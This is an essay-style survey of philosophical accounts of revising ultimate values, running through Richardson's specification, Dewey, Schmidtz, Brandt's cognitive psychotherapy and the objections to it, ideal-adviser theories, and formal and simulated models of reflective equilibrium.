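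Richardson's alternative depends on a relation he calls specification. In the chapter *Specifying ends* (Richardson, 1994), he distinguishes it from deducing an action from a rule and from finding a means to an end. One end specifies another, or one norm another, when it is a more definite version of it. The more definite version adds relevant details about who should pursue the end, when and how, and anything that satisfies it also satisfies the original.

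Suppose that Nora, a cellist with a four-year-old son, wants to be both a good parent and a serious musician, each for its own sake. Her quartet tours for a hundred nights a year, and her son has started asking every morning whether she is leaving. She could give up one end, like the person in an example from *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality* who realises that a swimming race clashes with a soccer match on television and drops one or the other. That is fine for choosing how to spend an afternoon, but Nora can't bear to lose either end. She could try to score them on a common scale, but she has no idea what unit would measure both.

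On Richardson's method, a musician with children begins by stating what she has assumed her ends require. She has assumed that being a serious musician means touring and that being a good parent means being home every evening. Specified this way, her ends conflict, but neither specification follows from the vaguer end, since some serious musicians never tour and some good parents work nights.

She then looks for other specifications. Perhaps her aim in music is to play difficult works with people who are better than she is, for an audience that listens. Perhaps her aim as a parent is to be someone her son can count on, in which case how often she is away matters less than whether he knows when she will be back. She could ask the quartet to take a residency in her city and make two short tours a year, on dates her son knows in advance.

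Removing the conflict isn't enough to make the change rational, because she could also have removed it by deciding that a good parent is one who hires an excellent nanny. Richardson recognises that if nothing makes such changes rational, a critic may say that showing people deliberate about ends is a "purely verbal victory". He answers that a specification should cohere with the person's other commitments. In his 1986 dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, the standard was the best fit among all of one's ends.

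*Practical coherence*, another chapter of the book, rejects the view that values form a pyramid whose top supports everything below. The points a person is surest of are likely to be specific and scattered. Nora is more certain that she should be at home when her son is seriously ill than of any theory of parenthood. She has also promised the second violinist not to break up the quartet, and she believes that children benefit from seeing adults absorbed in their work. The residency fits all three, but the nanny doesn't fit the first. If the residency had clashed with one of them, she could have revised either. She must decide for herself when to stop deliberating, since no principle settles it; Richardson writes, in a sentence that Garver quotes, that it is "the sovereign deliberator who declares closure".

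The best argument that Nora has not revised an ultimate value is that, by the definition of specification, whatever satisfies the new version of her end also satisfies the old one. She therefore wanted to be a serious musician before and still does. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, makes a similar point against the Aristotelian version of the idea. Someone choosing between a maroon tie and a blue one need not be asking whether to wear a suit at all, so deliberating about the parts of an end does not amount to assessing the end.

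The best argument on the other side is that the vague end was never definite enough for Nora to be pursuing it. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s that was supposed to take each passenger from one station to another without changes or stops. The government and its main contractor spent about half a billion francs on it. A commuter might say "build it", but Millgram says the right answer is "build what?", because there was not yet a goal that anyone could take steps towards. In the same way, it was the touring life that got Nora onto trains, and she may have wanted that life for its own sake.

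Her later behaviour could show which description is right. Suppose her son grows up and the quartet offers her the old schedule. If she accepts at once, touring was an ultimate value all along, and for some years she cared about something else more. If touring no longer appeals to her, even though she is free to do it, she has lost an ultimate value. And if she would refuse other good ways of being a serious musician in order to keep the residency, she has gained one. Richardson's method is compatible with all these outcomes, because it ends in a decision about how to conceive of an end, and her desires may or may not follow.

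Garver also describes someone who sets out to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more he sees of medicine. This is more obviously a revision, but not a specification, since practising law is not a way of being a doctor. One could say that he had always wanted a useful profession and has now specified which one, but then the redescription objection applies. The method therefore faces a dilemma, because the more clearly a change is a specification, the easier it is to say that the ultimate value stayed the same.

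Coherence may also be too sensitive to circumstances to make revision repeatable. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that even minor changes in a person's situation can radically change which set of goals is most coherent, unless the standard includes some stability over time. If Nora's mother moved in next door, a touring career might fit best again. But building stability into the standard favours whatever specification she happened to reach first. Garver also notes that some people would rather hold an end without reasons than secure it by reasoning that could later overthrow it. Nora's son, for example, would probably prefer that she not reconsider her devotion to him.

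### Dewey on what ends cost

Nora reconsidered touring because of its bad effects on her. John Dewey thought that people should appraise all their ends in this way. Earlier, in *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he had noted that to value something can mean either to prize it for its own sake or to compare and judge it. Dewey (1939), in *Theory of valuation*, argues that judgement applies to ends as well as means, because what a person aims at is always a foreseen result, reached by particular means and with particular side effects.

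Dewey illustrates the connection between ends and means with Charles Lamb's comic story about the origin of roast pork. Villagers discover the taste when a house burns down with pigs inside, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want pork. If an end had its value quite apart from the means, Dewey says, this would not be absurd.

This story does not seem to show a change of ultimate value. A villager who stops burning houses likes pork as much as ever. He presumably always preferred a house to a dinner, and has only now noticed that he was trading one for the other. Dewey would answer that we cannot separate liking an end from being willing to take trouble over it, because the care people devote to the means measures how much they value the end. But this conflates giving up a pursuit with giving up the desire for it. A climber who stops climbing when her daughter is born may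 still want to climb for the rest of her life.

Dewey's claim is stronger when learning what an end requires changes how a person sees the end itself. Suppose a swimmer wants an Olympic medal for its own sake, then sees what years of training have done to her teammates and stops admiring champions. She would not want the medal even if the organisers disqualified her rivals and sent it to her, so she has done more than decide that winning demands too much sacrifice. Such changes do seem to happen. But an accurate estimate of the sacrifice isn't enough to produce them, since another swimmer could learn the same facts and want the medal more because it is so hard to win.

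According to Garver, Dewey also had a practical reason for rejecting ends in themselves, which is that belief in them contributes to fanaticism. This is a good reason to encourage people to reappraise their ends, but it doesn't show that reappraisal extends to everything they want for its own sake. Nor did Dewey think that people should treat everything as a means. He wrote in *Educational Values* that even arithmetic ought at some time to be "a good to be appreciated on its own account", and that a pupil who has never appreciated it this way will use it less well as a tool.

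### Choosing an end in order to have one

If it can be useful to want something for its own sake, a person might acquire an ultimate value on purpose. Schmidtz builds a theory of rational choice on this possibility. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants to settle on a career but has no idea what to do with her life. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school, and in time pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because one achieves it by coming to have other ends. Particular maieutic ends, such as settling on a career or a spouse, serve the more general one of finding things to live for.

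Schmidtz argues that Kate's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it, so she can choose surgery in order to have a career without surgery being a means to having one. He may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it would be odd to infer that he must stop wanting to write when he retires. If Kate wanted to be a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason when she stopped caring about prestige. But if she chose surgery in order to settle on a career, she no longer has that goal once she has achieved it, and she remains committed to surgery.

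Schmidtz uses Kate's marriage to argue that she does not pursue everything as a means to her more persistent goal of finding things to live for. Suppose she married to have someone to live for, and her husband dies. If her devotion to him had been a means to that goal, she would now transfer it to someone else who could serve the same purpose. She can't, because over the years she has become devoted to him in particular.

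This also answers the suggestion that Kate has only filled in the content of an old desire. Schmidtz's metaphor of a life with compartments to be filled by ends could support that suggestion, but he adds that the contents reshape the compartment until nothing else fits. An ultimate value with no acceptable substitute is a new one, even if it began as a way to fill a gap. The account explains how people gain ultimate values better than how they lose them, though it does allow that the search for a career can start again if Kate comes to reject surgery.

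Schmidtz says people often grow into an end by habit rather than by an act of will, so a Humean can treat Kate like the woman who took up chess hoping to come to love it. In Parfit's terms, Kate's reasons are state-given because they concern the benefits of having the end, not the merits of surgery. Schmidtz claims only that final ends can be rational as choices, "not as ends per se".

Schmidtz argues that the chain of justification need not stop at an end that a person merely happens to have. People begin with a biological desire to survive. Finding things to live for strengthens their will to live, so the desire to survive gives them a reason to look for such things. Once they have found some, survival is also valuable as a means to those things. The original instinct starts this process, but the justification no longer depends on it. Every choice in the resulting circle serves something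 else in it, and Schmidtz thinks that nothing is left to justify. But a monk and an arms dealer could each complete such a circle and have the same kind of justification for their choices.

Schmidtz offers some rough ways to compare prospective ends. A good one makes a person feel that she is doing something important, draws on her talents, and is demanding without being overwhelming. It also helps if other people depend on her. Drug addiction does badly by these standards, since it weakens the capacity to pursue or care about anything else. But a violent cult might do very well, because it could give a lonely and capable recruit difficult work, comrades who rely on him, and a powerful sense of importance. The standards measure how much an end gives someone to live for, and a cause can give him a great deal to live for even if he would have been right to avoid it.

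Kate also can't check her choice by waiting to see whether she is glad of it, because people tend to grow into what they pick. Schmidtz advises picking an option and hoping to grow into it when none stands out. He describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because his capacity to care about anything else is withering. The grandmaster is as satisfied as he can now be, but he might have been capable of greater satisfaction if he had chosen differently.

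## Testing desires against the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by asking which would last if the person faced the facts vividly and often. The test does not depend on whether the person is glad to have a desire. It also does not require anyone to know beforehand what is worth wanting, which mattered to Brandt because he suspected that people's moral intuitions mostly reflect their upbringing. For the same reason, he rejected reflective equilibrium as a method for ethics.

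### Cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy. In it, a person repeatedly brings to mind all the available information that bears on a desire, "in an ideally vivid way, and at an appropriate time". Available information includes what the science of the day accepts and what public evidence supports. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it would not survive.

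Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name "cognitive psychotherapy" is misleading. Brandt studied therapies that change what patients want, but he kept only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. He left out the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values along with the information.

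The test applies to ultimate values. Brandt counted a desire as intrinsic if the person would still have it without thinking about the likely consequences. Hubin gives the example of wanting children, a desire that would be irrational if it did not survive repeatedly and vividly imagining dirty diapers, sleepless nights and endless squabbles. He adds that there may also be points in favor of having children, which Brandt's procedure would include. The same desire can be rational in one person and irrational in another who knows the same facts. The test also sets a weak standard, because Brandt called a desire rational as long as it was not irrational to have. A person who lacks a rational desire therefore need not be making any mistake.

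### Four ways for a desire to go wrong

Brandt thought that desires typically fail the test because of how people learned them, and he described four kinds of mistake. One is basing a desire on a false belief. Suppose a boy believes that professors spend their days talking about great books, and by the time he is thirty he wants to be a professor for its own sake. He would never have wanted this if he had known that professors also have to do committee work. The second is acquiring a desire artificially from one's culture, without any experience of the thing itself. A child who hears adults sneer at refuse collectors may grow up dreading manual work that she has never tried.

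The third kind comes from generalising from untypical cases. Adrian Piper discusses an example in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of her book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Children whose parents disapproved of play, or punished it, may become joyless adults who are averse to relaxation and humour. Their parents were unusual, but the aversion extends to play in general. The fourth kind is an exaggerated desire produced by early deprivation. For example, a woman who grew up poor may keep hoarding money in a comfortable old age, when she no longer thinks of anything to spend it on.

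Brandt expected such desires to weaken because he thought people acquire them by classical conditioning, the kind of learning that Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. When something neutral regularly accompanies something pleasant or painful, a person comes to like or dislike the neutral thing too, and the attitude spreads to similar things. Psychologists can usually weaken a conditioned response through extinction, which means presenting the signal many times without what used to follow it. They can also train a subject to discriminate between the original signal and others like it.

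Brandt thought people could do much the same to themselves in imagination. The man who dislikes play pictures an afternoon of cards with friends and reminds himself, as vividly as he can, that nobody in the room disapproves and that his parents were not like most people. Each session works like a trial in which the tone sounds and no shock follows. He probably knew all this before he began, so his beliefs may not change. That is why Brandt required repetition, and why we cannot easily redescribe the result as correcting a belief about means.

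### The return of extinguished responses

Later research suggests that extinction is a poor model for getting rid of a desire. Pavlov had noticed that a dog's extinguished response could return after a rest. In 1979, the year of Brandt's book, Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles published experiments in which rats learned to fear a signal in one chamber and then lost the fear in another. The fear came back when the rats met the signal in the first chamber again. A few shocks without the signal can also bring back an extinguished fear. In a 2004 review, *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction*, Bouton concluded that during extinction the animal learns something new that inhibits the old response but does not destroy the original learning. The new learning depends more on the setting than the original learning did.

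If human desires work like this, it is often unclear whether a desire would survive Brandt's procedure. The man who dislikes play might reflect at his desk until the aversion is gone, enjoy cards with his friends all winter, and feel the old disgust again at his parents' table. The merits of play are the same in both places, which counts against calling his aversion irrational at the desk and rational at the table. Brandt could require people to repeat the exercise in many settings over a long time, much as therapists do to make relapse less likely, but this assumes that the return of the aversion is a failure of the treatment. By Brandt's definition, it could equally be evidence that the aversion was rational, and he cannot choose between these descriptions without first deciding whether the man has reason to dislike play.

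It is also uncertain how much facts alone can change what a person likes. Camilla Luck and Ottmar Lipp, in *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear?* (2015), taught volunteers to associate an image with electric shocks, then told some of them that no more shocks would come and removed the electrode. Bodily signs of fear fell at once, but these volunteers kept rating the image as unpleasant. Brandt was concerned with what people like and want, so the ratings matter more for his view than the bodily signs do. They challenge his view but do not refute it, since the volunteers received a single announcement rather than the long and vivid exercise he described.

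Conditioned fear may also have little to do with people's deepest values. A rat's fear of a tone is not much like a woman's devotion to her sister, and people may learn such devotion in other ways. Norman Daniels, whom Sennett quotes, complained that the classical learning theory behind Brandt's account "may be only a fragment of an adequate learning theory". This complaint weakens the evidence from extinction research, but it also removes Brandt's main reason for expecting mistaken desires to fade.

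### Whether the procedure is a kind of reasoning

Even if the man does lose his aversion for good, a drug might have had the same effect, as might a therapist who rewarded him for every game he played. Sennett argues that this is a problem for Brandt. If a desire's sensitivity to facts shows that it is the kind of thing that can be rational, a chemist could equally say that its sensitivity to drugs shows that it is just a state of the neurons. Drugs can alter beliefs too, but they disrupt the normal process of forming beliefs, whereas evidence works through that process. Sennett sees no ready argument that repeated vivid images change desires without a similar disruption.

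He also finds it arbitrary that Brandt kept repetition, vividness and good timing but excluded relaxation. Some of the therapies Brandt drew on combine facts with relaxation or hypnosis, and they may work because of the combination. Brandt can reply that repeating a fact adds no new values, whereas a therapist's prestige might, and Sennett grants that what Brandt kept may be more innocuous. Still, a person can know that the last train leaves at ten without having pictured it forty times. If a desire changes only after the fortieth repetition, we have some reason to think that something other than the information changed it.

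For similar reasons, Piper accuses Brandt of conflating conditioning with deliberation. She thinks he really offers a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. She also notices a tension between his procedure and his Humean view that people act only on present desires. In her example, a twenty-year-old knows that at sixty she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away to worry her. Piper suggests that if the facts can still extinguish her desire to start smoking, they have changed what she does without relying on any desire. That would be a counterexample to the first premise of the Humean argument, but only if extinction is reasoning, and Piper's own charge of conflation is a reason to think it isn't. Brandt's procedure may therefore be a way for a reflective person to change her ultimate values without reasoning her way to the new ones,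 much as taking up chess was for the woman who hoped to come to love it.

### Representing the facts

Brandt's test requires a person to represent the facts vividly, but the same facts can be represented vividly in many ways. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, argues that the outcome depends on which representation the person uses, so there may be no single set of desires that someone would have after facing the facts. For example, a climber who wants to attempt a mountain on which one climber in fifty dies could picture fifty people at base camp, forty-nine of whom come home. She could also picture one body at the foot of an ice wall and the phone call to the family. Both pictures are accurate, but she may keep her desire after the first and lose it after the second.

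Even if she uses every accurate representation, she must take them in some order and spend some amount of time on each, and no fact about the mountain determines how long she should spend on the kitchen. Hubin makes the related point that if the order in which people learn the facts affects which desires survive, a desire's survival means much less. This is the repeatability problem again, and it affects Brandt's test even if extinction is permanent.

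Another reply is that the best representation of an experience is the one most like having it. This helps with what frostbite or a summit feels like, but not with probabilities, since no experience is like having a two per cent chance of dying. Many of the facts that matter most to ultimate values raise the same problem because they concern risks, large numbers of people, or the distant future.

### Facts that put people off

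Even when the facts do remove a desire, they may not discredit it. Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), considers a man who enjoys eating with others but would stop wanting to if he vividly pictured what was happening inside their bodies. It would be odd to conclude that he should eat alone. Hubin's diner, who would lose his taste for tripe if he pictured its origin, is a similar case.

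Brandt can reply that his test requires repetition. Medical students who feel sick at their first dissection usually eat lunch as normal by the end of term, and the man might likewise get used to thinking about digestion and enjoy his dinners again. But this reply only works for people whose disgust fades. Others would stay disgusted, and we don't think their wish for company at dinner is irrational when other people's is not.

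A follower of Brandt might say instead that anatomy is irrelevant to dining. Brandt does count a fact as relevant to a desire only if its content affects that desire and it would not affect every desire in the same way. Hubin shows that this test excludes too little. Vividly recalling the Nazi atrocities might take away a person's appetite for dinner, and would do so because of their content. It might also strengthen his desire to oppose fascism, so it would not affect all his desires in the same way. By Brandt's test, the atrocities would then be relevant to whether he should want dinner.

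Hubin also argues that losing a desire after learning the facts does not in itself discredit the desire, and he explains why it can seem to. Suppose a friend wants to buy shares in a company that is about to crash. She would lose the desire if she knew, and she should not act on it. But the reason she should not is that the shares will not make her any money, which is what she wants them for. That she would lose the desire is not a further reason. An ultimate desire serves no further desire, so the facts cannot show that it fails to serve one. They can only make the person lose it, which is no reason against acting on it.

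Brandt devoted a chapter to why anyone should care whether a desire is rational in his sense. He argued that people prefer to have rational desires and feel dissonance when they don't, and that irrational desires tend to harm the people who have them. Both claims are plausible for most people. But as Hubin observes, they appeal to desires that people already have, and Brandt conceded that the argument does not work on someone who does not care about happiness or avoiding dissonance. The man who enjoys dining in company may care about both and still have no reason to give up his desire, because it does him no harm as long as he does not think about intestines.

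### Relevance and resistance

Piper objects that the relevance condition is circular. As she reads Brandt, information is relevant if it affects a person's desires, and it affects them if it is relevant. Suppose a man who drinks to reach oblivion reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver, and the article does not affect his desire to drink. By Brandt's definition, the article is irrelevant to whether his desire is rational, so nobody can accuse him of ignoring relevant information.

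The circle itself seems harmless. If we define a poison as a substance that harms people who swallow it, it follows that poisons harm people, but which substances do so is still a question of fact. The example does show that we cannot use Brandt's test to criticise anyone whose desires stay the same when they confront the facts. Brandt accepted this, writing that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that nothing will extinguish them, and that these desires qualify as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake, because an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends and still cannot stop drinking would then have a rational desire to drink.

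Sennett suggests that three categories would be more natural. Desires that weaken under the procedure would be irrational, desires that it creates or strengthens would be rational, and desires that it leaves unchanged would be neither. This avoids praising the alcoholic's desire as rational, but we still could not criticise it. The third category would also contain many of the desires that matter most to people, since a mother's love for her child may be just as unresponsive to information.

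The opposite worry is that the test counts too many desires as irrational. People learn nearly all their likings through conditioning that was peculiar to them in some way, so perhaps every liking would weaken if they kept reminding themselves how the thing they like differs from whatever it was once paired with. Brandt saw this danger and, in a passage that Piper quotes, listed "a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother", and even the desire for one's own happiness as attitudes that might turn out to be irrational.

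He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection would *actually* diminish it, however easily we can imagine that happening. Piper replies that there is no difference, because what would actually happen in hypothetical conditions is itself only something we imagine. She seems to be wrong. A lump of sugar that nobody ever puts in tea would actually dissolve if someone did, and a pebble would not, although we can imagine it dissolving.

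Her other point is better. If the answer depends on what would really happen, we have to run the procedure to find out which desires are rational. Brandt therefore could not say in advance that benevolent desires are rational, which he wanted to argue. His answer also has an unwelcome consequence for people who want to revise their values. The more thoroughly someone's upbringing instilled a value, the less reflection will diminish it, and so the more likely it is to count as rational. For example, devotion to a cult could count as rational if the cult indoctrinated its members from a young enough age.

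### Ideal advisers

Other philosophers who use informed desires to define what is good for a person have usually required much more information than Brandt did. In Murphy's (1999) comparison of several such theories, Henry Sidgwick, in the nineteenth century, and Peter Railton, in the 1980s, appeal to perfect or full information, while Brandt appeals only to established facts. Railton's version, which Loeb (1995) quotes, also has a second-order element, since it defines a person's good as what he would "want himself to want", or to pursue, if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

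The second-order element gives Railton an answer to Gibbard that Brandt did not have. Suppose the man who likes company has an informed counterpart who knows everything about digestion and would rather eat alone. The counterpart also knows that the actual man never thinks about digestion and has a wonderful time at dinner. He can therefore want the actual man to go on wanting company, even though he no longer wants it himself. The informed self serves as an adviser whose own desires the actual man need not adopt.

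Such an adviser could also compare whole lives. Rosati (1995) describes the promise of these theories as lifting people out of their limited perspectives. Someone who knew what it would be like to live each of the lives open to her, such as that of a nun or a politician, would come to prefer one of them, or a few that tied for best. If this worked, it would give reflection on ultimate values a definite target, even for people who could never fully reach it.

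Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. The adviser needs to know what each life is like for the person living it, and it is hard to see how she could learn this. Reports may not be enough, because an enthusiastic description of convent life may mean little to someone who has never prayed. If she instead lived the lives one after another, she would enter the convent with memories of a career in politics, and much of what a nun's life is like depends on not having them. Sobel's own example is a life among the Amish, which is different for someone who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. If the adviser forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, she would judge the convent from a point of view that no nun has, and it is not obvious that hers is better.

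Rosati objects that an adviser who could appreciate every life would need traits that no single personality can combine. People appreciate a life partly through their own temperament, so a quick, competitive person may be unable to feel what is good about a slow, quiet life. A person might also reasonably ask why she should accept the preferences of an adviser so unlike her. So much information could also weaken the adviser's capacity to value things. Someone who has vividly experienced a thousand marriages may no longer be able to care about one in the way that makes a marriage worth having.

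Loeb adds that full-information theories have the same problems as Brandt's test. The adviser's wishes may depend on how she received her information, and facts may cause desires in her without justifying them. He concludes that philosophers should abandon the approach.

How damaging this is depends on the role of informed desires. *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's article, includes a passage that distinguishes two possibilities. A person's informed response might track an independent truth about what she has reason to do, or it might be what makes something true. Most defenders of these theories hold the second view. If they held the first, they could treat a preference that varied with the order in which the facts were presented as a measurement error. On the second view, there is no independent truth for the adviser to get wrong. If different presentations lead her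 to different preferences, either there is no fact about which life is best for the person or the theory needs a reason to privilege one presentation.

People can test their desires without knowing everything. A student torn between medicine and law does not need to imagine every possible life, and a month in a hospital and a month in a court would teach her a good deal. The objections of Sobel and Rosati are therefore stronger against defining a person's good as what she would want if fully informed than against gathering facts. But a person may be unable to compare even two lives if one involves a transformative experience, which she cannot imagine beforehand and which changes what she cares about. And a new fact may not bring the student closer to what she would want if she knew everything. A month in which she happened to see only the worst of medicine could leave her further away.

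Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a person's informed self cannot want her to want something that it would be irrational for her to want. It can therefore recommend a desire only if there is some particular way she could rationally acquire it, which limits its advice to what it could reliably convey to her. If the student would love a life in medicine but nothing anyone could tell her now would make that credible, her informed self cannot reasonably want her to want it yet.

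## Reflective equilibrium, and whether different starting points converge

In reflective equilibrium, the method that Brandt rejected, a person starts from her existing moral convictions, looks for general principles that fit them, and adjusts both until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Philosophers are usually using it, often without saying so, when they test a principle against an example and then either amend the principle or accept an implication they dislike.

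### From rules of inference to justice

Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace the method to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it to explain what justifies rules of inference. For Goodman, rules and the inferences we accept are justified by their agreement with each other. We amend a rule if it would allow an inference we are unwilling to make, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend.

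John Rawls gave the method its name and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He started from "considered judgments", which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. He also set aside judgments she has little confidence in. The rest can be about particular cases or general principles, and all remain open to revision.

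In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her considered judgments and makes only minor corrections. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, compares this to writing a grammar that describes how somebody speaks. Suppose a man judges that a diligent worker should earn more than a lazy one, and that a lottery winner has done nothing to earn his money. The principle that people should get what they deserve fits both judgments, so he could reach a narrow equilibrium by accepting it. Rawls preferred a wide equilibrium, an idea Norman Daniels developed further. To reach one, the man must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology and free will. If he comes to think that diligence depends mostly on luck in one's genes and childhood, he may give up both the principle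 and his judgment that the diligent worker should earn more.

Daniels added that the background theories need some support of their own. Suppose the man's only reason for deciding that nobody is responsible for being lazy was that he hated to see lazy people go hungry. This theory would then give him no further reason to feed them.

Philosophers disagree about how much the search for reflective equilibrium may change a person's views. On what Michael DePaul calls the conservative interpretation, a person only removes inconsistencies from the judgments she began with, and how strongly she first held each one determines which she gives up. DePaul remarks that perhaps a machine could do this. On the radical interpretation, which he and Knight both prefer, she may abandon even her firmest convictions, as in a religious conversion, and experiences other than argument may legitimately change her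 mind. Knight thinks a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women may be correcting for a limited upbringing, even if the film has no philosophical content. Knight would require people to seek out such experiences wherever they can.

### Applying the method to one's own values

Rawls and Daniels were mainly concerned with beliefs about justice. Two beliefs conflict if they cannot both be true, and a person who notices this has to give one of them up. Two ultimate values usually conflict only because she cannot satisfy both, and she can act on one while still wanting the other, like the climber who stopped climbing when her daughter was born. A conflict between ultimate values therefore gives her less reason to revise them than a conflict between beliefs would.

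Rawls's conditions on considered judgments are also harder to meet for ultimate values. A citizen thinking about tax law can try to ignore what she would pay, but nobody deciding what to live for is disinterested. The condition of confidence is also ambiguous, since it could refer to how strongly a person wants something or how sure they are that it is worth wanting. A smoker may badly want a cigarette and have no confidence that it is worth wanting. Even if he concludes that smoking doesn't fit with anything else he cares about, he may still want to smoke, just as Nora the cellist's desires might not have changed.

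Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, reports T. M. Scanlon's distinction between descriptive and deliberative interpretations of reflective equilibrium. On the descriptive interpretation, the method portrays the moral view someone already holds. On the deliberative interpretation, which Scanlon considers primary, it is a way of deciding what to believe. A person who used the method descriptively would learn about her own values, but she could revise them only by using it deliberatively.

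Eggleston proposes that a moral theory can fit an intuition without implying it, as long as having the intuition is good by the theory's standards. For example, act utilitarianism implies that it may sometimes be right to punish an innocent person, which most people find appalling. A utilitarian could still approve of their being appalled if people who react this way do more good. The proposal is attractive for personal values. Suppose a man's only general principle is to reduce suffering. This principle doesn't imply that his own daughter matters more than a stranger's, but loving her more might be good by its standards, since children with devoted parents probably suffer less. The drawback is that more theories pass a more permissive test. Eggleston accepts this and relies on other considerations to choose among them.

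### One person, two equilibria

Suppose Ruth has three ultimate values. She wants to carry on her family's pig farm, she wants no animal to die on her account, and she wants to live abroad. The farm matters most to her, so we can give it a weight of 4, the animals 3, and living abroad 2. The farm conflicts with each of the other two values, but those two do not conflict with each other.

Ruth examines her values one at a time. For each, she adds up the weights of the conflicting values she still holds. If the total is greater than the value's own weight, she gives the value up. Otherwise, she keeps it.

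| What Ruth examines first | What happens | Where she ends |
|---|---|---|
| The farm | The animals and living abroad together outweigh it, 5 to 4, so she gives up the farm. Nothing now clashes with the other two. | Animals and living abroad |
| The animals | The farm outweighs them, 4 to 3, so she gives them up. The farm then outweighs living abroad, 4 to 2. | The farm |

Both results are stable. If Ruth keeps the farm and later reconsiders either the animals or living abroad, the farm still outweighs either one. If she emigrates and later reconsiders the farm, it still loses by 5 to 4. So she could reflect every month for the rest of her life and confirm her choice each time, without discovering that she would have chosen differently if she had started somewhere else.

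Ruth did worse by her own weights when she kept the farm, because the other two values together weigh more. She would have noticed this if she had compared whole sets of values instead of examining them one at a time. That is easy with three values, but if someone can accept, reject or have no opinion on each of a hundred sentences, there are $3^{100}$ possible positions, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, and nobody can compare them all. Comparing whole sets would also not settle the choice if living abroad had a weight of 1, because the two sets would then tie.

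Ruth's weights at least stay fixed. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a LessWrong post, points out that a real person may have several equilibria, depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or she may have none, because her conclusions keep changing as she revisits arguments.

### A formal model

Descriptions of reflective equilibrium are usually vague about which adjustments to make. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, give exact rules that a computer can follow. Their model starts from a fixed list of sentences about some topic and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. An agent has a set of commitments $C$, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory $T$, a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list. Three measures determine how good a combination is:

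- *Account* is how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1, and each implication of the theory on which the agent has no commitment costs 0.3.
- *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences. A theory with a single principle gets the maximum.
- *Faithfulness* is how well the agent has preserved her initial commitments $C_0$. Each one she drops or reverses costs 1, but adding new ones is free.

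Every measure has the form $1 - x^2$. For account and faithfulness, $x$ is the total cost divided by the number of sentences. For systematicity, $x$ is the number of principles beyond the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies. The overall score is a weighted sum:

$$Z(C,T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A\, A(C,T) + \alpha_S\, S(T) + \alpha_F\, F(C \mid C_0)$$

The agent keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score. She then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and that the score never falls.

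One of their examples uses seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4, so nobody can consistently accept both 1 and 2. The agent begins by accepting 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The agent first adopts 2 and 3 as her theory, then brings her commitments into line with it by accepting 2 and denying 1 and 4. Next she simplifies the theory by removing 3, and finally she drops 3 from her commitments because the theory no longer supports it. By the model's formulas, her scores after these four steps are 0.970, 0.987, 0.991 and 0.992, and no further step raises her score.

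At the first step, though, a theory made up of sentences 1 and 7 would have scored equally well, and the model breaks ties at random. If it had picked that theory, the agent would have ended with sentence 1 as her only principle. She would then have accepted 4 and denied 6, the reverse of what she now believes. Ruth's two outcomes depended on her examining one value at a time, but this agent compares every possible theory and every possible set of commitments at each step and can still reach two equally good outcomes.

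The commitments in this model have no individual weights, so it does not cover Ruth's case, although Beisbart and colleagues say that weights would be easy to add. They also ran 500 simulations with random starting commitments. In 95 per cent of these, the agent reached a state that no other state outscored, and in 75 per cent of those, the theory implied all of her commitments and nothing else. The two figures fell to 88 and 65 per cent when the researchers varied the weights of the three measures instead. The process is therefore fairly good at finding a high-scoring state, but these results do not show that it leads different people, or the same person on different occasions, to the same state.

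### What simulations show about convergence

*Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) describes how Andreas Freivogel used the model to study convergence. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and gave each two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 runs. In 13,621 runs, the agent could reach at least one full equilibrium, a best-scoring state in which the theory implies exactly her commitments. About 77 per cent of these runs had only one such equilibrium, so the random choices during a run usually made no difference. But in the 2,444 pairs where each starting point led to a single equilibrium, the two equilibria were the same in only 648 pairs, or 27 per cent.

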